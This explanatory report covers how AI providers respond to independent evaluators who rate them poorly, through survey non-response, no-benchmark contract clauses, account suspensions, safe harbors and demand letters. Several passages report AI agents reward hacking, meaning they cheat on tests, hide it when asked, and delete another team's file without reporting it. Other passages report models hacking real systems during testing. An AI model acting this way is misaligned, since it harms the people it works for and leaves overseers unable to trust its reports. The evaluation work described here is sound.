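# How AI companies put pressure on evaluators who rate them poorly

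## Who rates AI products, and how companies usually respond to a low score

Independent evaluators test, grade or rank AI products made by companies they do not work for. The products include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, the language models that run them, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some evaluators grade the company instead, on whether it publishes safety rules, lets outsiders test its models or protects whistleblowers. Most public data on the safety of AI models still come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report. Outside evaluations are therefore one of the few ways buyers can check what a company says about itself.

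A *provider* is a company that offers an AI product. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, is the provider of Grok. An *evaluator* is a person or organization outside the provider that tests, grades or ranks its product or safety practices and publishes the result. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, is an evaluator. The term excludes a provider's own safety team and consultants whose findings go only to the client.

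Some providers have responded to poor results with legal letters, lawsuits or attacks on the researchers. Judging how common this is requires knowing what companies at the bottom of a ranking usually do.

### The evaluators

Academic teams mostly build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run on many models. Stanford University's HELM Safety is one. Other evaluators reuse its scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, includes two Stanford benchmarks among its indicators, so a model's low score on these benchmarks can also lower its maker's grade in the index.

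Nonprofit graders write for the public and lawmakers. They include Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute, the French group SaferAI and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and publishes an AI Index. Many are also advocates, so a low-rated company can easily reply that they are biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its worries.

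The security startup Gray Swan is a commercial tester. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of the models' training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A tester in that position may be grading its customers, or companies it wants as customers.

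Governments also test AI models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. Its staff read transcripts of models attempting 40 hacking exercises and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task using a solution it found online.

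These bodies depend on providers to different degrees, and a provider can take more away from those that need more from it. Common Sense Media needs little more than an account and a phone. In one test, the British institute switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, which ordinary customers cannot do.

### What a low score can cost

The most obvious effect of a low score is lost customers. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tells parents not to let teenagers use Grok, and the organization says its ratings, research and other resources reach more than 150 million users worldwide. Business buyers also read scorecards. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a firm planning to host an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) for its employees wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

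Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published "frontier safety frameworks", policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that investors can use ratings of these policies to judge their exposure to AI risk, and regulators can use them to check legal compliance and find gaps that call for new rules. California law sets fines of up to $1 million each time a large provider violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Someone who reads the frameworks closely may well notice a breach before the state does. For instance, the SaferAI team observes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

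It is much harder to say how large these costs are. For example, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on January 14, 2026, the date of Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026). The nonprofit released its rating of Grok on January 27, so the rating cannot have caused the investigation, and any customers Grok lost that winter had several reasons to leave. But fear of a loss can be enough for a provider to involve its lawyers, even if no loss has been measured.

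### Disputing a result and punishing it

Providers often have honest grounds to dispute a rating, because rankings change with the method. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI team scored only what each company's framework promises, whereas AI Lab Watch also counted other work, such as published safety research. Neither method is wrong, but Google DeepMind could fairly object to the first ranking and Meta to the second.

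A *rebuttal* disputes a result with evidence or argument and asks the evaluator only to correct errors. For example, a provider might show that the testers ran an outdated version of its model. *Pressure* is an act that makes it harder or riskier to publish a result or keep it up, such as a legal threat, an attack on the author's integrity or a withdrawal of access. A provider that closes a laboratory's account the week after a bad benchmark result is applying pressure. A letter that makes a sound statistical objection but also threatens a lawsuit counts as pressure because of the threat.

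A *demand letter* is a letter, usually from a lawyer, that threatens legal consequences unless the recipient does something, such as issue a retraction. A typical message is "Withdraw the paper within ten days or we will sue for defamation." A cease-and-desist letter is a demand letter that tells the recipient to stop doing something, such as running further tests.

In a *core case*, an AI provider puts pressure on an evaluator over a poor result for its AI product. The dispute over a study of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, is an example. A *comparison case* lacks one of those elements. X's 2023 lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, over the center's research on hate speech on X, is a comparison case because X is a social network, not an AI product.

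### Four scorecards and the replies to them

The broadest of the recent scorecards is the AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey it sent them. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged their marks. Anthropic came first with a C+. Three companies failed, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 points: xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33.

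The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places, and the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four. The grading produces some of this pattern, because engagement with the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and the answers give the panel evidence it would otherwise lack. The pattern alone therefore does not show that companies with something to hide stay quiet. Not answering may have affected xAI's grade. Its score was 0.05 below the 0.7 that corresponds to a D-, and if the six domains count equally, a third of a letter grade more in any one of them would have closed the gap.

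xAI had cooperated before. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that four of the five American companies had answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, with Meta the only holdout. xAI came fourth that time, with a D. In the next edition the two companies traded places: Meta answered and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI did not answer and fell to seventh. Why xAI stopped is unclear. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there had been little interest in the survey at first and that the present turnout "shows that they care". The turnout had not grown since December, however. Five companies answered both times, out of eight and then out of nine.

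Ignoring a voluntary survey is not pressure, since the institute could publish without the answers and did. It is also poor evidence of how a company reacts to a bad grade, because the survey comes before the grade. Mistral rebutted its grade in a statement to Axios. It argued that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models, because the businesses that deploy such models can build in their own safety controls. "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power," the company said.

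The argument has some merit. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, meaning further training by the user, and a company that gives away its model files can hardly prevent fine-tuning. But open weights do not explain Mistral's F for its safety framework, because a company can publish a framework whether or not its weights are open. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised at Seoul to publish one and had not done so. Axios quoted no reply from xAI or DeepSeek.

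Common Sense Media rated Grok "Unacceptable" in an assessment released in January 2026, and in its press release called it "among the worst we've seen" (Common Sense Media, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 22, 2026, its testers used accounts for imaginary users aged 13 to 17 on Grok's app, its website and its account on X. They avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers would not know. Even with "Kids Mode" on, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas, and in long conversations a companion character meant for teenagers began using the voices and explicit material of the adult characters.

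*'Grok' Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds* (Klein, 2026) reports that X did not respond when Education Week asked for a response. By then xAI had reacted to the wider scandal over sexual deepfakes, or faked sexual images of real people. It limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9 and restricted the editing of photographs of real people on January 15. X and xAI also blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking". These were responses to the public and to governments, made before the rating was published, so they do not count as a reply to Common Sense Media.

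The SaferAI study is the most systematic of the four. Its researchers checked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and the bottom three were Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The researchers call the benchmark aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down.

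Cohere could have defended the gaps in its framework. It leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models that copy themselves, because Cohere considers research on how likely these dangers are to be immature. It is unknown whether Cohere, Naver or Magic ever answered the study, so they can't be counted either way.

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat (also called reward hacking) by fooling the scoring system or crossing a line they should not cross. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (Claude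 Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but far too small to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the other two.

TechCrunch asked Google and xAI, among others, for comment, but its report contains no reply from either. The tracker was two days old at the time. Google, at least, has a reason not to attack Gray Swan's credibility over the tracker, because doing so would also undermine a result in Google's favor. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on a different Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads.

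| Scorecard | Lowest-rated | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | xAI (F) | Did not answer the survey, though it had answered the previous one; no public reply known |
| | DeepSeek (F) | Did not answer the survey; no public reply known |
| | Mistral (F) | Did not answer the survey; rebuttal in the press |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | xAI's Grok ("Unacceptable") | No answer to Education Week |
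| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Cohere (8%), Naver (10%), Magic (11%) | Unknown |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8% cheating) | No comment in the first report |
| | xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9% cheating) | No comment in the first report |

Anthropic, at least, has responded more warmly to government testers. In August 2026 the British institute reported that models had hacked real systems during a test with internet access. Anthropic replied that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely, which shifted some attention from the model to the test.

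### Letters that nobody sees

Excluding the SaferAI study, the table holds six low ratings. One drew a rebuttal, five drew no known public answer, and none drew any known pressure. These cases show that companies do not always respond to a low rating with open pressure, but six are too few to show that such pressure is rare. Suppose the six were independent and any pressure would have come to light. Even if 39% of low-rated companies applied pressure, six cases in a row without any would occur about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the table cannot rule out a rate that high. The six are also not independent, because three of them are ratings of xAI. If each of the four companies counts only once, the highest rate the table cannot rule out rises to about 53%.

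The weaker of the two assumptions is that pressure would become public. A demand letter is private unless somebody publishes it. An evaluator who gives in has reason to keep quiet, out of embarrassment or because a settlement requires it, and a company that got its way has no reason to publicize it. Suppose, for illustration, that one low-rated company in five sends a letter and one letter in four becomes public. Then only 5% of low ratings would lead to a public letter, and there would be about a 74% chance that six low ratings led to none, the same result as in the table.

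Successful pressure can also keep a scorecard from being published or get it taken down. All four evaluators in the table published their results, which are still up. If a provider had talked a fifth evaluator out of publishing, its scorecard would be missing from the table.

Reporters seldom ask about lawyers' letters, which is another reason the lack of any report of one is weak evidence that none was sent. Education Week asked X to respond to the findings, and TechCrunch asked for comment on the scores. Neither question would reveal whether a lawyer had written to the evaluator, and an evaluator still negotiating with a provider might prefer not to mention it. In Gray Swan's case, a letter might not have been written yet. A plain statement from an evaluator that it had received no threats would be much better evidence.

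Most of the letters that become public are released by evaluators who decided to resist and thought publicity would help them, so the known cases probably make pressure look less effective than it is.

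## Contract terms and refused access: control before a score exists

Demand letters and lawsuits come after a bad result, but a provider can also prevent the result from being produced. Testing a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers usually requires opening an account and accepting the maker's terms. The terms may forbid publishing test results or using the methods a test requires, and they usually let the company close the account of anyone who breaks them. A company that sells only to selected customers can also refuse the evaluator access.

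General contract terms affect which results people produce, and a company that dislikes a score can later cite a term the evaluator broke. They are still not a core case of pressure on evaluators, because they apply to every customer and are not a response to a particular result.

### The DeWitt clause

A *no-benchmark clause* is a contract term that forbids testing a product or publishing test results without the seller's consent. The software industry often calls it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a standard set of database queries, the Wisconsin Benchmark. They ran it on several systems and published the results, naming the products. Oracle's database was very slow.

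In the usual story, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, demanded that the university fire DeWitt, and Oracle then changed its license to forbid such publications. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) repeats the part about the license. The evidence for the demand is fairly good. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt recalled that Ellison had called the department chairman and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him. DeWitt's earlier account, in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, written around 1991, is milder and mentions only that one company's chief executive, whom it does not name, repeatedly complained to the chairman of unfair treatment. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from DeWitt.

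The origin of the clause is less certain. "Everybody soon inserted this clause," DeWitt told Dyck, adding that IBM still had not. He did not say that Oracle was first. Alec Muffett's blog post *The DeWitt Clause* quotes and questions a Wikipedia passage saying that Ellison also banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin students. DeWitt did not mention a hiring ban to Dyck. Oracle uses such a clause today in its developer license, which forbids users to "disclose results of any program benchmark tests without our prior consent".

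DeWitt believed that his benchmark mattered mainly because it named the products. Database companies began publishing competing numbers and had to fix the weaknesses it exposed, and the large performance differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. A no-benchmark clause removes that incentive even when research continues. Databricks blames such clauses for the many studies that compare anonymous systems, which are of little use to buyers. DeWitt's group went on to produce two more benchmarks but tested only one system with them to avoid another fight, and neither benchmark attracted much interest. DeWitt later wrote that "being gun shy was a mistake."

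### The same clause in AI contracts

Some AI companies now use similar terms. Luma AI's *Terms of Service*, last updated in May 2026, forbid users of its image and video generators to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Cognition AI's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, from January 2026, use almost the same words for the company's coding tools. Read literally, "performance information" covers much more than formal benchmarks, including a blog post reporting that a tool failed four tasks out of ten.

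A customer who publishes such a post breaks the contract. Luma AI may then suspend the account immediately, and Cognition AI may suspend or end access without a refund. Either company could also sue, though it might struggle to prove its losses. A small laboratory is probably more likely to lose the tool halfway through a study than to be sued.

Cognition AI's contract makes it easier to publicize good results than bad ones. The company may use a customer's name and logo in its marketing, and the terms provide for written case studies if the customer consents. Cognition also asks customers to help it correct defects, but a dissatisfied customer who reports the product's error rate to the company may not publish it.

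A contract binds only the people who accept it, so an evaluator might ask an existing customer to run the test. But Luma's customers also promise not to let "anyone else" do what its terms forbid.

### Rules against the methods of testing

A provider can obstruct testing without mentioning benchmarks. A serious test of a language model may involve hundreds of questions, often asked several times each because the answers can vary. Researchers normally write a program to send the questions and collect the replies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover ordinary consumer accounts there, prohibit "programmatically extracting data or Output".

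The usual alternative is an API, a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI's *Business Terms* limit how customers may extract data, and OpenEvidence's *API Terms of Service* allow extraction only through the API. But testing through an API can miss features of the consumer app, such as Grok's "Kids Mode", and evaluators may have to test those by hand.

Many companies' terms also forbid using a product to build a competitor. OpenAI, for instance, bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This rule should not affect an organization that only grades answers, since it isn't building a model. Luma AI's equivalent rule is much broader and also forbids use "in a manner otherwise detrimental to Luma's business", which arguably includes using the product to write a damaging review.

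Safety tests can conflict with a provider's usage policy, which lists what customers may not ask a model to do. To learn whether a chatbot will give a teenager instructions for self-harm, a tester has to ask for them, and asking may break the policy. OpenAI's European terms also ban bypassing "safety mitigations", which testers attempt when checking whether they work.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaking through a model's guardrails. Anthropic's rules were the most detailed. Other rules were vague enough that researchers had to guess what the company meant, and a company could change them during a study. Disputes could also be expensive to settle, since xAI's terms send them to Texas and DeepSeek's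 send them to Hangzhou, China.

### Closed accounts and safe harbors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest account of how these rules affect researchers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They reviewed seven AI companies' policies and drew on their own and their colleagues' experiences. They found that much of the research that had exposed flaws in AI models broke the companies' terms, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often.

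In January 2024, the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing a suspended account was expensive, because Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses. Its terms of December 2023 also warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

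This would be a core case if Midjourney suspended Southen because of what he found. But the company gave no reason, and it may have been enforcing its rules against requests for copyrighted material. Southen is also one of the paper's 23 authors, so the paper's description of the suspension isn't independent.

The authors withheld details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge the companies' motives in those cases either. Readers also cannot calculate from the paper how often suspensions happen. The authors acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to start, and that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. Many researchers had turned to Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own machines without risking an account. As a result, a company that gives away its models may get more scrutiny than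 one that requires users to log in.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies adopt two kinds of *safe harbor*, a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its procedure for reporting flaws, and would waive the terms that prohibited their work. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts. Researchers could register a project in advance, and if the company's filters flagged an account, staff would check the registration before suspending the account. Ideally, an independent reviewer would decide appeals. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Neither safe harbor would protect researchers from criminal charges, for example for generating illegal images.

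Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. They did not protect a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher testing their products had acted in good faith.

In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to a prepublication draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was an improvement, but the word "academic" leaves it unclear whether journalists and nonprofits such as Common Sense Media are covered. Cohere already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the harmful output they obtained.

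Progress since then has been uneven. In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused researchers' request for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright law, that would have let them bypass technical protections to study bias in AI systems without risking a lawsuit. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but it helps researchers only where a provider adopts it. The gray areas that Davidson and colleagues found in late 2025 suggest that many researchers still cannot tell in advance whether a test is allowed.

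### Testing by hand: the Stanford study of legal tools

Refusing access is easiest for companies that sell specialized products. Most legal AI systems are available only to institutional customers such as law firms, according to *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article by Guha, Zhang and colleagues. Academics generally cannot test these systems through an API either.

Without an API, a tester has to enter each question in a chat window and copy out the answer. At three minutes a question, 200 questions take ten hours. Running them five times on each of four products takes 200 hours, and a lawyer still has to grade the answers. With an API, a program could collect the same answers overnight. Slow testing also makes the results easier to rebut, because the provider may have updated the product before the study appears.

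In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies had advertised their tools as a remedy for hallucinations, the false statements and invented cases that chatbots sometimes produce. The researchers wrote 202 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

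Researchers studying hallucinations in AI legal research tools tested Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's main tool, but Thomson Reuters turned down their requests to use its equivalent, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The first version of their study, released in May 2024, therefore tested a narrower Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated on about 17% of the questions.

Critics correctly objected that the study had compared two different kinds of product. It had done so because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to its comparable product, the Westlaw tool. The company then gave them access, and in the revised study the tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

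Both companies disputed the findings, but neither is known to have threatened the researchers. LexisNexis said it had promised reliable links to legal citations, not that every answer would be perfect. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%, and that the researchers had asked questions of a kind its customers rarely ask. Guha and colleagues note that Thomson Reuters had never before published an error rate for the tool. The refusal of access came before there was any poor result, which makes this a comparison case.

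The 33% and 10% figures could both be correct. Suppose the Westlaw tool gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 45% of difficult ones. Its error rate would be 33% on a test in which 70% of the questions are difficult. If one in eight customer questions is difficult, its error rate in ordinary use would be 10%. Lawyers would want to know both numbers, since they presumably need the most help with difficult questions.

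The Stanford team made its questions available, so others can judge whether they were too hard. Thomson Reuters did not explain how it built its own test, and Guha and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can explain the gap. Two of these researchers, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, also worked on the original study and have an interest in defending it, but the Stanford figure is still the only one readers can check.

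### The providers' reasons for limits

Providers have a legitimate reason to limit automated queries and to ask large-scale testers to identify themselves. A rival can send a model many thousands of questions and use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, and the provider may find that traffic hard to tell from a large benchmark. Banning the publication of results does little to prevent such copying, because nobody can copy a model from a table of scores.

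Security raises a similar difficulty. A researcher who tests whether a model will explain how to build a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two apart is the main challenge for a technical safe harbor. Publishing a successful attack can also help criminals before the company has fixed the flaw. Delaying publication by 90 days would remove much of that risk, whereas a no-benchmark clause can keep the result secret indefinitely.

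Providers also fear unfair tests, sometimes with reason. The Wisconsin Benchmark simulated a single user, so it didn't measure how a database handled many people at once. DeWitt called this its most critical failing, and the executive who complained about the benchmark may have had a point. Tests by competitors deserve particular suspicion. In 2021 the data company Databricks published an excellent result for its own product and a much worse one for its rival Snowflake.

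But companies' own tests can be just as misleading, and a no-benchmark clause doesn't restrict those. Guha and colleagues describe how Google used nonstandard prompting to claim that its Gemini model outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known test, although GPT-4 did better under standard conditions. Paxton AI, a legal technology company, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark", but the task was so easy that very simple programs got nearly everything right. If customers cannot publish their own results, buyers have little evidence to check such claims against.

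Database companies have tried less restrictive terms. After its dispute with Snowflake, Databricks began requiring anyone who publishes results for its product to let Databricks publish results for theirs. Small Datum (2021), a database blog, calls this the "DeWitt Embrace Clause". Amazon's cloud business already had a similar term, quoted in Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020). A reciprocal term discourages rivals from publishing slanted comparisons, because the other side can do the same to them, and a university that sells no software gives up nothing by accepting it. PlanetScale, another database company, also used to have a no-benchmark clause, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, which argues that fair benchmarks help customers ask better questions.

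Snowflake answered Databricks with its own result and said that anyone could repeat the test for about $300. An AI company that considers a benchmark unfair could do the same.

### Two American laws against gag clauses

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalize customers' reviews. It defines reviews to include a "performance assessment", which fairly describes a benchmark. Offering a contract with such a term is also illegal, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the ban.

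Someone who buys a Luma subscription for personal use and publishes a test of it therefore has a strong argument that the no-benchmark clause is void. Most evaluators have a weaker argument. The Act protects individuals who are parties to a contract, but universities and nonprofits often sign as organizations, as do most customers who accept Cognition's enterprise terms. The Act also covers only terms the customer had no real chance to negotiate. It may not cover free accounts, because it concerns contracts for selling or leasing goods and services. It protects the review but not the method of testing, so a provider could still close an account for sending automated queries.

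The other law, the 21st Century Cures Act, also passed in 2016, is narrower in subject but protects more people. It led to a 2020 federal rule that bars companies with government-certified electronic health-record software from stopping anyone from discussing matters such as the software's usability, its security or users' experiences with it. The rule protects hospitals and researchers as well as individual doctors, and it applies to negotiated contracts. Companies may still restrict some discussion, for instance of features that users cannot see or products not yet on the market.

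This rule probably covers an AI feature inside certified record software, but it does not cover a separate chatbot for doctors if the chatbot's maker has no certified product. A hospital that buys such a chatbot under a negotiated contract can therefore agree to keep the chatbot's error rate secret, and neither law would release the hospital from that promise.

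## Demand letters: what they claim and why they can work without a lawsuit

A demand letter costs a provider little to send and has almost no legal force. The recipient breaks no law by ignoring it, and only a court can award damages or order someone to take down a page. Some evaluators give in anyway, because defending against a lawsuit is expensive, even one the provider would almost certainly lose.

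### The parts of a letter

In April 2022, lawyers for AudioEye wrote twice to Adrian Roselli, a self-employed consultant who tests whether disabled people can use websites. AudioEye sells software and services meant to fix accessibility problems. This is a comparison case because the lawyers described the product as automation, never as AI. Roselli published both letters and his reply in *My Cease & Desist from AudioEye* (2022).

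A demand letter normally identifies the statement the company objects to. AudioEye's lawyers objected to a tweet Roselli sent to J.D. Power, an AudioEye customer, after he found a fault on its website: "You rely on AudioEye. Please be aware it does not work." They claimed defamation and interference with AudioEye's business, and demanded that Roselli remove his posts. On April 1 they told him only to act "immediately". On April 13 they gave him two days and wrote that AudioEye would otherwise go to court.

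They also told him to keep every document about AudioEye, including private messages. This demand is the only part of a letter that can have legal effect. In the United States, a person who expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence, and a court can punish anyone who destroys it.

AudioEye argued that it combined automation with human testing, that the fault on J.D. Power's site was minor, and that every provider's customers had similar problems. Its own review had found serious errors on 41 of 55 sites that used a competitor. These points alone would have made a reasonable rebuttal, but AudioEye also threatened to sue, which turned the letter into pressure.

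Recipients should check such letters carefully. Roselli had also tweeted that a legal settlement "banned" AudioEye, and the lawyers quoted the settlement to argue that he was wrong. He pointed out that they had cut the words "such as those currently provided by companies such as AudioEye and AccessiBe", which made AudioEye's software an example of what would not be good enough under the settlement.

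Even so, Roselli deleted three tweets on the day of the deadline. He told the lawyers that he still believed the tweets were accurate, but that he had neither AudioEye's money nor a lawyer.

Demand letters also have a legitimate use. They give an evaluator who has made a mistake the chance to fix it before anyone pays for a trial, and some American states limit the damages a news publisher owes if nobody first asked it for a correction.

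### What the company would have to prove

To win a defamation case in the United States, a company must show that the evaluator published a false statement of fact about it, was at fault and damaged its reputation. Courts presume the damage for some serious accusations. A company prominent enough to count as a public figure must show that the evaluator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, while a private company usually has to show at least carelessness. OpenAI or Tesla would probably count as a public figure in a dispute over the safety of its best-known product, but a small startup might not.

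The Supreme Court applied the stricter test to a product review in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A consumer magazine had written that the sound of instruments wandered about the room when played through Bose's loudspeakers. The trial judge found this false because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. Bose still lost, fourteen years after the review, because it had not proved that the magazine knew the description was wrong.

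Product disparagement is a related claim about the quality of a company's goods rather than the company's character. A false report that a chatbot invents one citation in five could qualify. The company generally has to prove that the evaluator knew the report was false or did not care whether it was, and that the report caused a specific financial loss, such as customers canceling. Few companies can easily separate the effect of one bad review from everything else that affects sales.

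A breach of contract claim requires a valid agreement, a broken term and usually a resulting loss. Truth is not a defense, so even an accurate test can break a no-benchmark clause such as Luma AI's.

Lawyers sometimes make other claims, such as trademark misuse and false advertising. Flock Safety, which makes license-plate cameras, accused a website that maps such cameras of both. The site did not rate anything, so the case is only a comparison. Responding for the mapmaker, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that federal law allows this kind of trademark claim only for famous marks, and that Flock was not a household name (EFF, 2025). The mapmaker refused the demand.

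These rules make a grade hard to attack if the evaluator explains the basis for it. Common Sense Media's rating of Grok as "Unacceptable" is a judgment that readers who see the test conversations can disagree with, so a court cannot easily call it false. But the nonprofit's finding that Grok produced harmful material with "Kids Mode" on is a statement of fact. If the testers had forgotten to switch the mode on, xAI could prove the statement false, and the rating would lose much of its support. Calling something an opinion also does not protect an evaluator who hints at undisclosed facts, for example by giving a company an F and adding that "we know how they get their safety numbers".

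The AudioEye dispute involved the same distinction. The company sued Roselli in 2023 even though the tweets had been deleted, and his lawyers argued that "doesn't work" was no more a literal statement of fact than calling a film "unwatchable". The parties settled, so no court ruled on that argument. *#AudioEye Has Dropped Its Suit Against Me* (Roselli, 2024) reproduces a joint statement in which both sides agreed that his remarks were opinions based only on AudioEye's toolbar. AudioEye also agreed to give at least $10,000 to the National Federation of the Blind.

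A specific finding is easier for a company to challenge. MeetingTV sued the security company Koi over a report on browser extensions. This is another comparison case, because the product was an extension and not an AI model. According to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026), MeetingTV argues that its extension is not among the identification numbers listed in the report, and suggests that AI may have caused the error. MeetingTV has offered no direct evidence that AI was to blame. But anyone with the report can check the list, so a mistake of that kind would be dangerous for an evaluator.

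### Tesla and the Dawn Project

Tesla's demand letter of August 11, 2022 is a central example. Two days earlier, the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by the software entrepreneur Dan O'Dowd, had launched a national television campaign to ban "Full Self-Driving" Beta, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The group had tested a Tesla Model 3 on a track, and its video appeared to show Teslas using the software hitting child-sized mannequins at more than 20 miles per hour.

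Two days later a Tesla lawyer, Dinna Eskin, wrote to O'Dowd. Tesla (2022) objected to the claims that its software would not recognize children and would run them over. It demanded that the group:

- stop showing the advertisements
- remove the test videos from its own and other websites
- publish a retraction within 24 hours
- reveal who had paid for the tests, and whether Tesla's competitors had
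- name any regulators that had endorsed its methods

Tesla also told the group to preserve its records and threatened to use "all legal remedies". The last two demands on the list went well beyond correcting an error. Outside a lawsuit, O'Dowd had no general duty to tell Tesla who funded him, and nobody needs a regulator's approval to publish a test.

In its defense, Tesla said the software did recognize pedestrians, including children, and would prevent or soften a collision "when utilized properly". It cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent testing body, in which a Model 3 and a Model Y avoided child dummies. Those tests measured automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, so they could not show how Full Self-Driving behaved. But it was fair to ask why emergency braking, which Tesla said all its cars had, did not stop the Dawn Project's car.

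Tesla called the group's testing "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent", mainly because the news site Electrek had reported that the software was not on. In *Tesla sends cease and desist to billionaire running smear campaign*, Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, objected that the advertisement showed the driver trying and failing to activate the software, and that a warning on the car's screen was too blurred to read. Lambert acknowledged that other footage from the group did show the software running, but asked why none of it was in the advertisement.

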